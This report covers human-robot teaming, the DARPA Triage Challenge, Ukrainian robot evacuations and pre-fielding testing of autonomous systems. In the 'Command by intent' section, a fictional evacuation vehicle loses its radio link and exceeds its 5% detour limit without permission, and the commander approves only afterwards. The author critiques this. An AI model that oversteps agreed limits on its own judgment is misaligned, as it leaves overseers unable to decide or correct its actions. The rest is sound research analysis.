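The usual names for these arrangements depend on who may change the level of autonomy. *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* (Palar, Terres and de Oliveira, 2020) takes its terms from earlier work by Hardin and Goodrich. Only the operator can change the level in adjustable autonomy, while both the operator and the robot can change it in mixed initiative. Hardin and Goodrich use "adaptive autonomy" only for systems in which the robot alone changes the level, which is much narrower than the usual meaning.

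Hardin and Goodrich compared these arrangements in a simulation in which 200 robots searched a map for five people. Mixed initiative did best when the simulated operator had some prior knowledge of the area. That makes sense because such an operator can give the robots information they lack, while one who sees only a robot's camera feed has less to add. However, the simulated operator never got tired or distracted, unlike a real one.

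Palar and colleagues built a system in which only the machine changes the level of autonomy. Their robot climbs gas storage tanks to inspect the welds. Its software reads the operator's joystick and an armband that senses muscle activity, then picks one of four levels from manual to autonomous. It takes more control only when the operator's actions endanger the task. Real operators tried it on simulated tanks, where the software can identify the right path from the weld. On a farm track, an operator who swerves may be making a mistake or may have seen a tripwire, and a robot that corrected the swerve could kill its passenger.

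A robot could ask before it takes over, but answering takes effort. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an experiment in which forty novices worked on a simulated air traffic control task with a computer that either suggested changes of control or imposed them. The researchers expected the extra work of accepting suggestions to hurt performance on the tasks that needed the most thought.

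Teams can avoid some of this by setting the rules in advance. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that search-and-rescue teams agree before a mission which conditions will change a robot's autonomy, and set measurable thresholds if the robot will make the change itself. For example, if a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs evacuating, it should pass the decision to a person.

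| Who may change control | Main strength | Main weakness | After the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | Can use knowledge the robot lacks | May not notice the need | No change is possible |
| Robot only | Reacts quickly | May overrule a person who is right | Still works |
| Either | Each can catch what the other misses | They may disagree about who is in control | Only the robot can act |
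| A rule agreed beforehand | People can predict it and train for it | Covers only situations that someone foresaw | Works if the robot can measure the trigger |

However control is divided, most designers want a person to be able to take it back. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. It separates sharing control during a task from humans' built-in authority to override the machine. In austere settings, that authority often depends on a radio, as it did for the blocked CERBERUS robot in Kentucky. A stop button on an evacuation robot would at least give a medic beside it some control.

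### The handover problem

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why taking control back is so hard. In an argument similar to Hawley's about Patriot, she wrote that designers leave the operator with whatever tasks they have not automated. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong, which requires the manual skill to steady the system and the mental skill to work out what has failed.

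Both kinds of skill fade without use. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, notes that people lose the finer points of control, such as how hard to push and when. A former expert can therefore be almost a beginner when taking over. Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

If an operator supervises five evacuation trips a week and the robot hands over control on one trip in 50, the operator drives by hand about once every ten weeks. If engineers make the robot ten times more reliable, that falls to about once every two years, and the remaining handovers will probably be the hardest ones. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants where people had once done the work themselves, but some robot operators may never have learned to do it by hand.

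Operators also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) stresses. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the scene, a robot moving at two metres per second will travel 40 metres before the operator is ready. If it alerts the operator only 15 metres from a crater, it will have to stop and wait, perhaps in the open. To keep moving safely, it would have to give at least 20 seconds' warning, so its monitor would have to predict trouble as well as detect it.

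Some remedies are easy to implement, though they don't help once the link to the robot is lost. Operators could stay in practice by driving the robot manually on outward trips, when there is no casualty aboard. When the robot signals that it needs help, the screen could show the reason and replay the last few seconds of video.

### Experiments with injected failures

Researchers at Arizona State University have studied what people do when an artificial teammate fails. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) describes experiments in which three-member teams used a simulated drone to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone, and a photographer took the pictures.

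In one experiment without injected failures, ten teams had a computer program as their pilot, ten had a novice human and ten had an experienced human. Teams with the program performed about as well overall as those with novices, but took longer on each target. The program seldom offered information before being asked, and Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, notes that its human teammates seemed to pick up the same habit.

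The later experiment, which Lematta and Cooke both report, introduced failures on purpose. Each of its 22 teams had two volunteers, recruited at a university, who believed their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a trained researcher in another room who imitated a program's limited abilities and failed at planned moments. The teammates could communicate only by text message. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, one to two weeks apart, with 11 or 12 targets per mission.

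The first mission had no failures. From the second onwards, the researchers caused failures of automation and of autonomy. In the automation failures, the pilot or photographer lost readings such as airspeed and altitude, and teammates had to send the missing figures by text. In the autonomy failures, the pilot misunderstood an instruction or flew on before the photographer had finished, and the humans had to repeat the instruction or order the pilot back. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly into enemy territory, and the team had to notice this and report it to an intelligence contact.

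The researchers measured how quickly teams dealt with targets, how well they did on each mission and how many failures they overcame, as well as their workload, trust, heart rate and brain activity. According to Cooke, teams overcame 65% of the automation failures, 64% of the autonomy failures and 41% of the attacks. Over the ten missions, they got better at overcoming automation failures, such as a broken display, but worse at overcoming autonomy failures, such as an autonomous teammate misunderstanding them.

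Lematta sorted 19 of the teams into five strong, seven middling and seven weak ones. The strong teams overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission and the weak ones 1.1, but that difference partly reflects the sorting, which used the number of failures overcome. Lematta asked whether strong teams tried more new ways of communicating. He counted messages with new content or a new combination of sender and recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets.

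Strong teams sent about 46 such messages per mission, middling teams 22 and weak teams 36. Only the gap between strong and middling teams was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard that accepts a 10% risk of a false positive. The middling teams handled individual targets almost as efficiently as the strong ones but had much lower mission scores. Lematta suggests that they concentrated on the routine. The weak teams sent many of these messages and still did poorly, so quantity was evidently not enough. Their messages may have been irrelevant or badly timed.

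Cooke's analysis also measured how long after each failure the team's activity changed most. Teams changed how they controlled the aircraft quickly when they overcame an autonomy failure, but their communication took longer to reach its greatest change when they overcame an automation failure. This is probably because a pilot flying the wrong way needs correcting at once, while replacing a lost display requires people to set up a new flow of information.

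Trust in the pilot fell over time in all the groups and was lowest in the weak teams. Distrust may have worsened those teams' performance or resulted from their failures. The strong teams reported a heavier workload than the average ones. Compensating for a faulty teammate takes effort, and someone already supervising several robots may have no capacity left for it.

The results come from volunteers who were in no danger and worked with a person pretending to be a machine. Their written guides also advised against sending unnecessary information, which may have discouraged the messages Lematta counted. But practice alone did not help, so the experiment gives a good reason to include misunderstandings by the machine in operator training, with feedback on how to correct them.

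### Matching trust to competence

Trust matters because it affects when an operator relies on the machine. Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting it when it would help.

Suppose a robot completes 99% of its trips in clear air but 60% in smoke, an operator driving it by hand completes 95% in either, and one trip in ten meets smoke. If the operator always leaves the robot in control, or always drives by hand, about five trips in a hundred fail. If the operator takes over only in smoke, between one and two fail, so most of the benefit comes from knowing where the robot is weak.

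*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how to teach people this. Sixty participants, most of them experienced video-game players, each flew an aircraft in a simulated surveillance game while a rule-based program flew another. Twenty read a six-page description of the program, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 did neither.

The program's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send that aircraft to inspect enemy weapons. Participants who had read about the program or practised with it did this more often, especially in the first two rounds, while the rest began to do so later. Average scores barely differed, at 1,287 for those who had read about it, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for those who had done neither. Those who had read about it used the program's strengths soonest, but many became too cautious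 to earn the highest scores. Those who had practised were more willing to let the program run on its own, though they reported more effort and frustration.

Seven participants gave the program so many detailed instructions that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. An operator who doesn't trust a robot can be overwhelmed in the same way. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test that combination. They also did not make the program fail, so their results can't show whether users familiar with it would notice when it became unreliable.

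Webb and Hunt propose a more ambitious approach for search and rescue, in which teams maintain "good enough" trust throughout a mission. Before the mission, people would learn how the robot makes decisions and where it might fail. During the mission, the system would estimate trust from signs such as where people look or how closely they and the robot move together. If trust fell below what a task required, the robot could explain itself or the team could give more control to a person. The proposal also allows for reducing trust when the robot is poorly suited to the task.

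That last provision is essential because a robot that made its operator more confident without performing any better would encourage misuse. The signs are also ambiguous, since an operator may stare at a robot out of distrust or because it is carrying a friend. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that teams formed in an emergency may not be able to use every part of the framework. Some of its measures have experimental support, but the framework as a whole is a proposal.

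### Command by intent

Officers already use mission command to direct people they cannot watch. A commander gives a subordinate the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that result. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose directing robots in the same way, as an alternative to "meaningful human control", in which a person has enough oversight of a machine to intervene. They argue that such close control relies on communications that an enemy can disrupt.

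In their fictional example, an unconscious soldier must be evacuated for surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, one runs partly under trees and may be blocked, and one is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

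On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, adding 2% to 3% to the journey, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. When the vehicle is partway along the detour, the commander receives the notification and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

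Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, and in this case the choice looks sensible. On a one-hour drive, the limit is three minutes and the detour exceeds it by 72 seconds, so waiting more than 72 seconds for permission would have added more time than the excess did.

But the commander told the vehicle to notify him and recommend a course, without saying whether it had to wait for an answer or what to do if none came. It went ahead because it judged that this served the commander's intent. The same reasoning could justify a detour of 70%, or 42 minutes. The orders also don't specify whether the dust delay counts towards the limit. If it does, the total is 9% or 10%.

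Nothing goes wrong on the detour in the story, but the commander approved it only after the vehicle had set out, so he had no real decision to make. If he had known of an enemy drone over the detour, he could only have warned a vehicle already on its way there. People consult a commander partly because he may know something they don't, and a vehicle without a link has to act on old information.

A better order would say what each limit means when nobody can answer. The table gives an example with invented figures.

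| Proposed detour | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up to 5% in total, under cover | Go and report | Go, and report when the link returns |
| Adds 5% to 15% in total, under cover | Ask first | Try to make contact for one minute, then go |
| Adds more than 15%, or crosses open ground | Ask first | Wait under cover for up to ten minutes, then return to the medic |

Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea, advance control directives, to Devitt, who introduced "meaningful human command" in 2023. These directives set out what a machine may do in a range of situations, much as patients can state in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak. When the link is lost, such directives work better than a general statement of intent, but they cover only situations that someone has foreseen. A general statement might still help in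 other situations if the machine interprets it correctly.

It is uncertain whether a machine can follow a commander's intent. In 2020 Bunker assessed armed robots against the principles of mission command and answered "yes and no" on this one. Hepworth and colleagues change the answer to "yes", largely on the basis of their own story, which illustrates what they mean but doesn't show that a real vehicle would behave that way. They also concede that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, a machine's side of shared understanding.

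Precise limits can fail when the machine's sensors are wrong, as can any safety rule that relies on those sensors. A vehicle with an incorrect estimate of its position could calculate that a detour stays under trees and then drive its patient into an open field.

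## How have robots done at finding and evacuating the wounded?

Real robots have searched for casualties and evacuated them, though the vehicle that chose its own detour to the hospital was fictional. In an American competition that ended in November 2026, drones and legged robots searched for people acting as casualties. In Ukraine, ground robots have carried wounded soldiers. The competition scored robots under known conditions, but nobody's life depended on the result. Public evidence from the war, where the conditions are real, consists mostly of accounts of single missions.

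### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, which also ran the Subterranean Challenge, started the Triage Challenge in November 2023. It deals with the first minutes after an attack, crash or earthquake, when casualties far outnumber medics. Each team sends in drones and ground robots to find the casualties, judge how badly each one is hurt and tell the medics whom to treat first. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) forbid the machines to touch a casualty or clear rubble, so the competition does not test whether they can carry people.

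For a full report, the robots have to determine a casualty's position, heart rate and breathing rate, any heavy bleeding or trouble breathing, the wounds on each part of the body, and how alert the person is, all from at least two metres away. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica report, describes how RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, measured heart rate and breathing. A camera on a robot dog picked up slight changes in the colour of the face to estimate the pulse, and a 3D camera tracked the rise and fall of the chest.

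The robot checks alertness by talking to the casualty. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which a robot dog with a language model told a casualty that it was there to help and asked the casualty to move an arm. Under DARPA's definitions, someone who makes no sound after two spoken prompts has no verbal alertness. A soldier deafened by a blast, or a villager who doesn't understand English, could therefore get the same rating as someone unconscious. Patriot's rules had a similar flaw, because they treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

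### Combining weak clues

Smoke, mud and clothing hide injuries, so a robot can rarely assess a casualty from one image. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes software that uses probability to combine the results of several detection programs and can still produce an assessment when some data are missing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the casualties at a scene are bleeding heavily. A camera program detects blood on 80% of them and wrongly detects it on 10% of the others. Breathing is fast in 60% of those bleeding heavily and 20% of the rest. If the program detects blood, the chance that a person is bleeding heavily rises from 30% to 77%. Fast breathing as well raises it to 91%, provided that the two clues are independent within each group. If smoke blocks the camera and the robot can detect only the fast breathing,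 the chance is 56%. The estimate is less certain without the camera but still useful, which is called graceful degradation.

This depends on the software registering that the camera was blocked. If the camera program reports "no blood" because the image showed only smoke, and the software treats that as a real observation, the estimate for the same person falls to 22%, and a medic would probably go to someone else first.

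The method also works only if the robots deliver data. The system in *Multimodal Bayesian Network* ran stably in two scenarios, an open battlefield and an ambushed convoy. In a third, an aircraft crash, technical problems limited the data so much that the paper excludes the scenario from its analysis.

### What the scores rewarded

For the 2025 event, DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists points for each correct part of a report and penalties for some of the wrong ones.

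| Part of the report | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position | +5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Trouble breathing, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Alertness of eyes, speech and movement | +2 each | −2 each |
| Wounds to head, torso, arms and legs | +1 each | −1 each |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | +1 each | 0 |

Teams earned more points for early reports. They could also score again if their robots detected a change in a casualty's condition, as long as the first assessment had been right.

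The penalties were too small to discourage guessing. A robot gained 4 points for a correct answer about bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong one, so it would gain points on average if its chance of being right was above one third. Choosing between "present" and "absent" by coin toss would earn an average of one point per casualty. Earlier rules may have been even more lenient. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), which reports on field tests with 20 simulated casualties, gives a scoring table with no penalty for wrong answers.

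Teams also lost the same two points for reporting that a bleeding casualty was not bleeding as for reporting bleeding where there was none. The first error is usually more serious, because the casualty may die. The second takes up a few minutes of a medic's time, though someone else may need those minutes. A high score therefore shows that a team's reports were accurate overall, but not which kind of error its robots tended to make.

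### Results in 2024 and 2025

The first event took place in September 2024 at a training site in Perry, Georgia. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists eleven teams with three runs each. Teams scored zero in 13 of the 33 runs, and six teams did so at least twice. Engineering Dynamics had the highest score in the second run, with 62 points, but scored zero in the other two. DART, run by the research organisation Battelle, won with scores of 79, 61 and 106.

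For ten of the eleven teams, the final score equals the average of the two best runs. This is a reasonable way to find promising technology, because a loose connector in one run needn't rule out a good idea. But it ignores the worst run, which matters most to anyone who has to rely on the machine.

The task stayed much the same in the second year, but the conditions got harder. *Systems Competition* describes dust, fog, smoke, flashing lights and the sound of gunfire. Some casualties lay under a shallow layer of rubble or in groups with their limbs overlapping. Others walked about, so a robot could count the same person twice. Some got worse if the robots took too long to reach them. In a separate exercise, DARPA (2025) had medics work alongside the teams' robots for the first time.

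Nine teams each made two runs, one at the site of a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and one at a night ambush. The last column of the table, which is not part of DARPA's ranking, gives the lower of each team's two scores.

| Team | C-130 crash | Night ambush | Total | Weaker run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 | 267 |
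| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 | 162 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 | 109 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 | 176 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 | 33 |
| Robotika | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART won the event, although its score fell by 64% from the crash to the ambush, where it came fourth. UAS-DTU scored two and a half times as much in the night-time ambush as in the crash. Four teams did worse in the ambush, four did better, and one scored zero in both.

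Darkness alone can't explain these differences. The two courses also differed in layout and perhaps in number of casualties, so 300 points may have been easier to earn on one than on the other. The changes in rank are more informative because every team faced the same two courses, and they show that a good result in one scenario was a poor guide to the next. Someone choosing a system by its weaker run would have picked Coordinated Robotics, which paid for its own entry and came third overall.

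The total score also doesn't show each team's strengths. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, RoboScout received the award for finding the most casualties that year, while DART won on points. A commander with plenty of medics might prefer the robots that miss the fewest casualties, while one with only two medics might prefer those that triage them correctly.

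### The final of November 2026

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA first tested the teams on separate skills, which it called gates. At the first gate, the robots had 15 minutes to find casualties, and the score depended on how early they found each one:

S = 100 × Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5Kᵢ) / (C × T)

The organisers count finds and false reports every five seconds. Lᵢ is the number of casualties found by the i-th count, Kᵢ is the number of false reports by then, C is the number of casualties on the course, and T is the number of counts in the run. A negative result is set to zero.

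Suppose there are ten casualties. A team that finds all of them at minute three scores 80. If it finds five at minute three and the other five at minute nine, it scores 60. A casualty found at minute three earns eight points, and a false report at the same moment loses four. As with bleeding in 2025, a report raises the expected score if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. At that threshold, two reports in three would send a medic to a place with no casualty. To discourage guessing, DARPA limited how many casualties a team could report and did not reveal the limit beforehand.

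The other gates were more specialised:

- At the second, robots had five minutes to sort casualties whose positions they already knew. The most urgent class was people with heavy bleeding who needed help within five minutes.
- The third tested the details of injuries, alertness and the order of evacuation.
- The fourth tested vital signs. A heart rate had to be within five beats per minute of the true value, and a robot could ask people to keep still for up to 30 seconds.

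The four best teams that met DARPA's autonomy requirement went on to work with medics. DARPA wanted to know how much such machines help medics sort casualties faster and more accurately. The drones went in first, and the medics followed ten minutes into each run. The medics' tablets showed a map with a coloured pin for each casualty. UA.News describes two 25-minute scenarios with two medics. One was a market hit by a tornado in daylight, and the other was a military base attacked at night.

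RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, reports that it overtook DART and also won a prize for measuring vital signs. Its drones searched open ground with colour and thermal cameras, while three robot dogs looked inside buildings and under vehicles. Mixed teams in the Subterranean Challenge divided the work similarly, but RoboScout's drones contributed more.

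### All the casualties, against about half

According to UA.News, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while a baseline group of medics without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

These are the competition's most important results, but they are thinly sourced. They come from UA.News' summary of another outlet's report, and Herschbach mentions neither the baseline nor the internal bleeding when describing the win. The summary doesn't specify how many baseline runs there were, whether the baseline medics worked on the same courses, or how long they had.

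The robots had a ten-minute head start. If the baseline medics had only the remaining 15 minutes, part of the difference came from the extra search time. That would still be a benefit when medics are on their way, since robots already at the scene could search before they arrive. But if the medics are already there, as they may be in an ambush, holding them back for ten minutes could kill people.

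The competition could not measure that harm because, under its rules, the casualties' conditions began to change only when the medics were allowed in. A real casualty who needed help within five minutes might have died before anyone arrived.

Finding people is also only part of saving them. In the last 15 minutes of a run, two medics have 30 minutes of working time between them. If each casualty takes three minutes, including the walk, they can treat only ten of the 24 on the course, however good the map is. The benefit then depends on whether those ten include the people who would otherwise die. DARPA scored the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time, but gave it only 20% of the weight. Finding people quickly and sorting them quickly counted for 25% each, and decisions about evacuation for 30%. The accounts of RoboScout's win don't give the share treated in time for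 either the team or the baseline.

The comparison also uses the winning team's result, which is more likely than the other teams' results to have benefited from luck. Herschbach quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying the event had "decisively proven" the advantage of teams of people and machines. The difference between half and all is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But to claim proof, DARPA would need to publish the other finalists' results and those of repeated baseline runs.

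### Manual control for nearly 40% of each run

UA.News also reports that RoboScout's operators used manual control for nearly 40% of the time in each run, although the robots could work autonomously. The rules may explain this, though it could also mean that the robots needed a lot of help.

DARPA gave 15 extra points, on top of a maximum of 100, to any team whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the 25-minute run. A team could steer by hand for up to ten minutes and still earn the bonus. RoboScout stayed just inside that limit, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it needed that much manual control or chose it because a skilled pilot was a little faster.

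The figure is even harder to interpret because DARPA counted time as manual control whenever an operator entered a marked area around the controls. If one person steered one drone while four other robots drove themselves, the rules appear to count all of that time as manual. So the robots may have done well over 60% of the driving.

People could help only with driving the robots. The software had to find the casualties, assess their injuries and sort them by itself, and team members could not confirm or reject its conclusions. It therefore did all of the analysis, one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish. Usually, a person checks the computer's judgement. Leaving people out of the analysis suits a test of the software, but a medic in the field would want to be able to correct a wrong label.

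### What actors and manikins cannot show

The casualties were actors with simulated wounds and manikins that breathed and bled. More runs of this kind wouldn't show whether the results hold for real casualties.

An actor playing a casualty can gasp and lie still, but his pulse won't race from blood loss. In a real patient, bleeding, heart rate, breathing and alertness change together, and software that combines weak clues depends on those links, which in a simulation are scripted. If bleeding people gasp more often in the script than in life, a system that learned from it will miss those who bleed without gasping. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, told Herschbach that its software uses past and live observations to infer conditions nobody can see. This makes the three cases of internal bleeding look impressive, but the software had to recognise simulated signs, and real bleeding may look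 different.

Jeremy Pamplin, the retired Army doctor who manages the programme, similarly thinks the teams still have to check their models on data from real trauma patients, because most of the training took place in simulated conditions, UA.News reports. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on RoboScout, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss what their training data did not include, whereas people are good at recognising unusual cases.

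The site was also much less austere than a battlefield. Robots had to report their satellite position at least once a second, and satellite coordinates defined the boundaries of most courses. A team whose satellite signals were jammed could not have met those requirements in the ordinary way. Teams had mains power, tables and fresh batteries, and the medics in Tucker's rehearsal received their maps over Wi-Fi. Up to six people could run the machines that assisted the two medics. DARPA did ban internet and cloud services, on the grounds that they are often unavailable after a disaster, so the software had to run on local computers.

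No enemy was trying to stop the robots either. A drone that hovers over a casualty for a clear picture, or a robot dog that talks aloud, could reveal a wounded soldier's position, but the scores did not reflect this risk. The competition is therefore better evidence of how robots would perform in civilian disasters than on the front line.

### Robot evacuations in Ukraine

Ukrainian ground robots carry the wounded, which the robots in Texas were not allowed to do. However, they reportedly account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations. At that scale, even a robot that never failed would make little difference to the total number of lives saved, though its reliability would matter greatly to the people it carried.

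Comparing robots with people is also misleading when robots carry out only a small share of evacuations. Commanders may send a robot only where a vehicle or stretcher party has no chance. Robots would then fail more often than people do, even if they were the better choice on every route they took. Robots could also look better than they are, if medics give them only stable patients because nobody is aboard to provide treatment. A fair comparison would need similar patients on similar routes.

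The published stories don't provide a success rate, because they are mostly about rescues that worked. Suppose robots attempt 100 evacuations and complete 60. If reporters hear about 20 of the successes and two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 91%. A monthly total of robot missions would not correct this unless it included failed attempts, named the units it covered and separated evacuations from supply runs. Evacuations need a separate count because losing one load in five may be acceptable when the load is ammunition, but is much harder to accept when it is a patient.

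The individual accounts, such as those by Murdoch and Dagens, are more useful for showing what goes wrong: mud, breakdowns, artillery fire and FPV drones. Engineers can reduce the trouble from mud and breakdowns with wider tracks or better connectors, but a drone pilot who has spotted the robot will adapt to whatever the engineers do.

These missions are also slow. The evacuation near Pokrovsk took seven hours, and another there reportedly took twelve. A robot moving steadily at walking pace would cover about 60 kilometres in twelve hours, several times the 14 kilometres in the evacuation that Vivdych reported. Robots therefore probably spend much of such a mission waiting, hiding, finding another route or getting unstuck, and making them faster would save little of that time.

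In a mission reported in November 2026, a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres, further than in most missions, along a route that had been scanned beforehand. A stored scan, which the robots in the Subterranean Challenge did not have, lets a robot plan a path around ditches and soft ground before it sets off. It also lets the robot correct the drift in its position estimate as it drives, even without satellite positioning.

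The distance is therefore evidence that a robot can follow a prepared route for a long way, which is valuable on a supply road it uses every night. It is much weaker evidence of how the robot would cope with a route it had never seen. The scan also goes out of date, and a longer route is more likely to have changed. If each kilometre has a 2% chance of a new obstacle, a 20-kilometre route has about a 33% chance of at least one. To judge the robot's own robustness, one would need to know how many obstacles it met that were not on the scan, and whether a person helped it past them.

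Someone also has to collect the scan before the robot sets out. This puts nobody at risk if a drone can do it from the air, but if a vehicle has to drive the route first, that vehicle makes the hardest trip.

### How much of the robustness belonged to the machines

In both settings, the robots succeeded with a lot of support. The table sets out where it came from.

| Source of robustness | RoboScout in the 2026 final | Evacuations in Ukraine |
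|---|---|---|
| The machine | Assessed casualties without help and navigated alone for at least 60% of each run | Carried the patient over ground too dangerous for people |
| Operators | Steered for nearly 40% of each run | Directed the recovery when Gimli stuck |
| Preparation | Rehearsed with medics on mock disasters | Scanned a 20-kilometre route in advance |
| Spare machines | Several drones and three robot dogs shared the search | Ardal freed Gimli, and one evacuation took four robots |

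Preparation probably mattered more in the final than is apparent from the scores. Paley credited the team's win partly to its habit of testing in the field, including exercises with an Air Force centre that trains medics. In the rehearsal that Tucker watched, two drones and three robot dogs searched a mock pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. The final used the same format, with two medics following a ten-minute search. A team that has practised this exercise many times will have fixed most of the faults that it can reveal. Zachary Bortoff, who wrote software for the dogs, told Tucker that nobody can predict how a robot will respond to "weird environments".

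Spare machines helped in both places, but they are less useful in an evacuation than in a search. If one of five search robots breaks down, the others can cover its area, and the team loses some time. If the robot carrying a patient breaks down, the patient is stranded until another machine gets through the same mud and drones. Unless the second robot can tow the first, as Ardal did, someone also has to lift the patient from one to the other. A badly wounded soldier can't do that alone, and the robot was sent because the area was too dangerous for anyone else to enter.

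The operator's contribution is the hardest to measure. RoboScout's operators took over for minutes at a time, with a good link and a team around them, while an operator in Ukraine may have to steer for hours as an enemy tries to jam the signal. A skilled operator with a working link can make a mediocre robot look robust. Neither the competition scores nor the accounts from the front show how much the robot could do for a patient on its own if the link failed.

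## How is robustness tested before a system is fielded?

Testers can find out how much a robot can do on its own because they control the conditions. They can cut the radio link, take away the spare robot and repeat the same trip ten times.

Suppose an army wants a new evacuation robot, a tracked vehicle that carries one casualty and drives itself when it loses contact with its operator. In the United States, the robot would go through two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers find out what it can do while the design is still easy to change. In operational testing, ordinary users try it in realistic conditions to see whether it is good enough for the job.

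### Requirements that testers can check

The army's first draft reads, "The robot shall avoid obstacles and evacuate casualties safely in all terrain." Nobody can test this requirement, because "all terrain" has no limit and tall grass may look like an obstacle on camera even though a tracked vehicle can drive through it.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists vague requirements among the main difficulties for testers. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" contradict themselves, because the tool is an object. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list will omit any that turn up later. Some engineers delete the behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designers to guess what the user needs.

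The guidebook recommends defining what the machine has to decide, what information it needs, how to judge the decision, and the conditions in which it has to decide. The evacuation robot, for example, has to choose whether to stop, return or continue after losing its link. It needs information on its position, the nearest cover and how long the patient can wait. A good choice exposes the patient to less risk than the alternatives. The robot has to choose well by day and by night, for up to 20 minutes without a link.

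The army also writes down the operating envelope: casualties of up to 100 kilograms, slopes of up to 20 degrees, mud up to 20 centimetres deep and visibility down to ten metres. Testers can check each figure, but soldiers will not always stay within these limits. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If soldiers start sending the robot through streams, there will be no driver aboard to work out a safe technique. Testers therefore need to measure how the robot behaves some way beyond the envelope as well as inside it.

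### Hazard analysis before the first drive

Before anyone drives the robot, the team looks for ways it could cause harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find dangers that arise when every component works as designed. The Department of Defense guidebook sets out four steps:

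1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as the patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as standing still in view of the enemy.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The operator directs the route planner, the planner directs the motors, and cameras and position estimates send information back.
3. It takes each command in the diagram and asks how that command could be unsafe.
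4. It works out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step uses four categories. The table applies them to the command "stop".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The robot pulls away while a medic is still strapping the patient in |
| Someone or something gives it at the wrong place | The robot stops in an open field |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot brakes after its front end has gone over the edge of a crater |
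| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot waits for permission to continue, while the operator believes it is already moving |

In the fourth step, the team finds a likely cause of the stop in the open field. A ridge blocks the radio, and the software's rule is to stop whenever the link is lost. No component has failed, so checking the radio, brakes and software separately would find nothing wrong. The team changes the rule and adds a test in which someone cuts the link at the most exposed point of the route.

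The guidebook describes a case in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some instructions for transferring control between the human and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might itself have been unsafe.

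That is better evidence than there is for Larwood and colleagues' method. But a fresh group of experts might have found some of the 50 issues by any method, and the count does not show how many would have caused an accident. According to the guidebook, the results also depend heavily on the analysts' skill. STPA does not estimate how likely each hazard is, so the team still has to decide which ones to test first.

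### Testing components on unseen data

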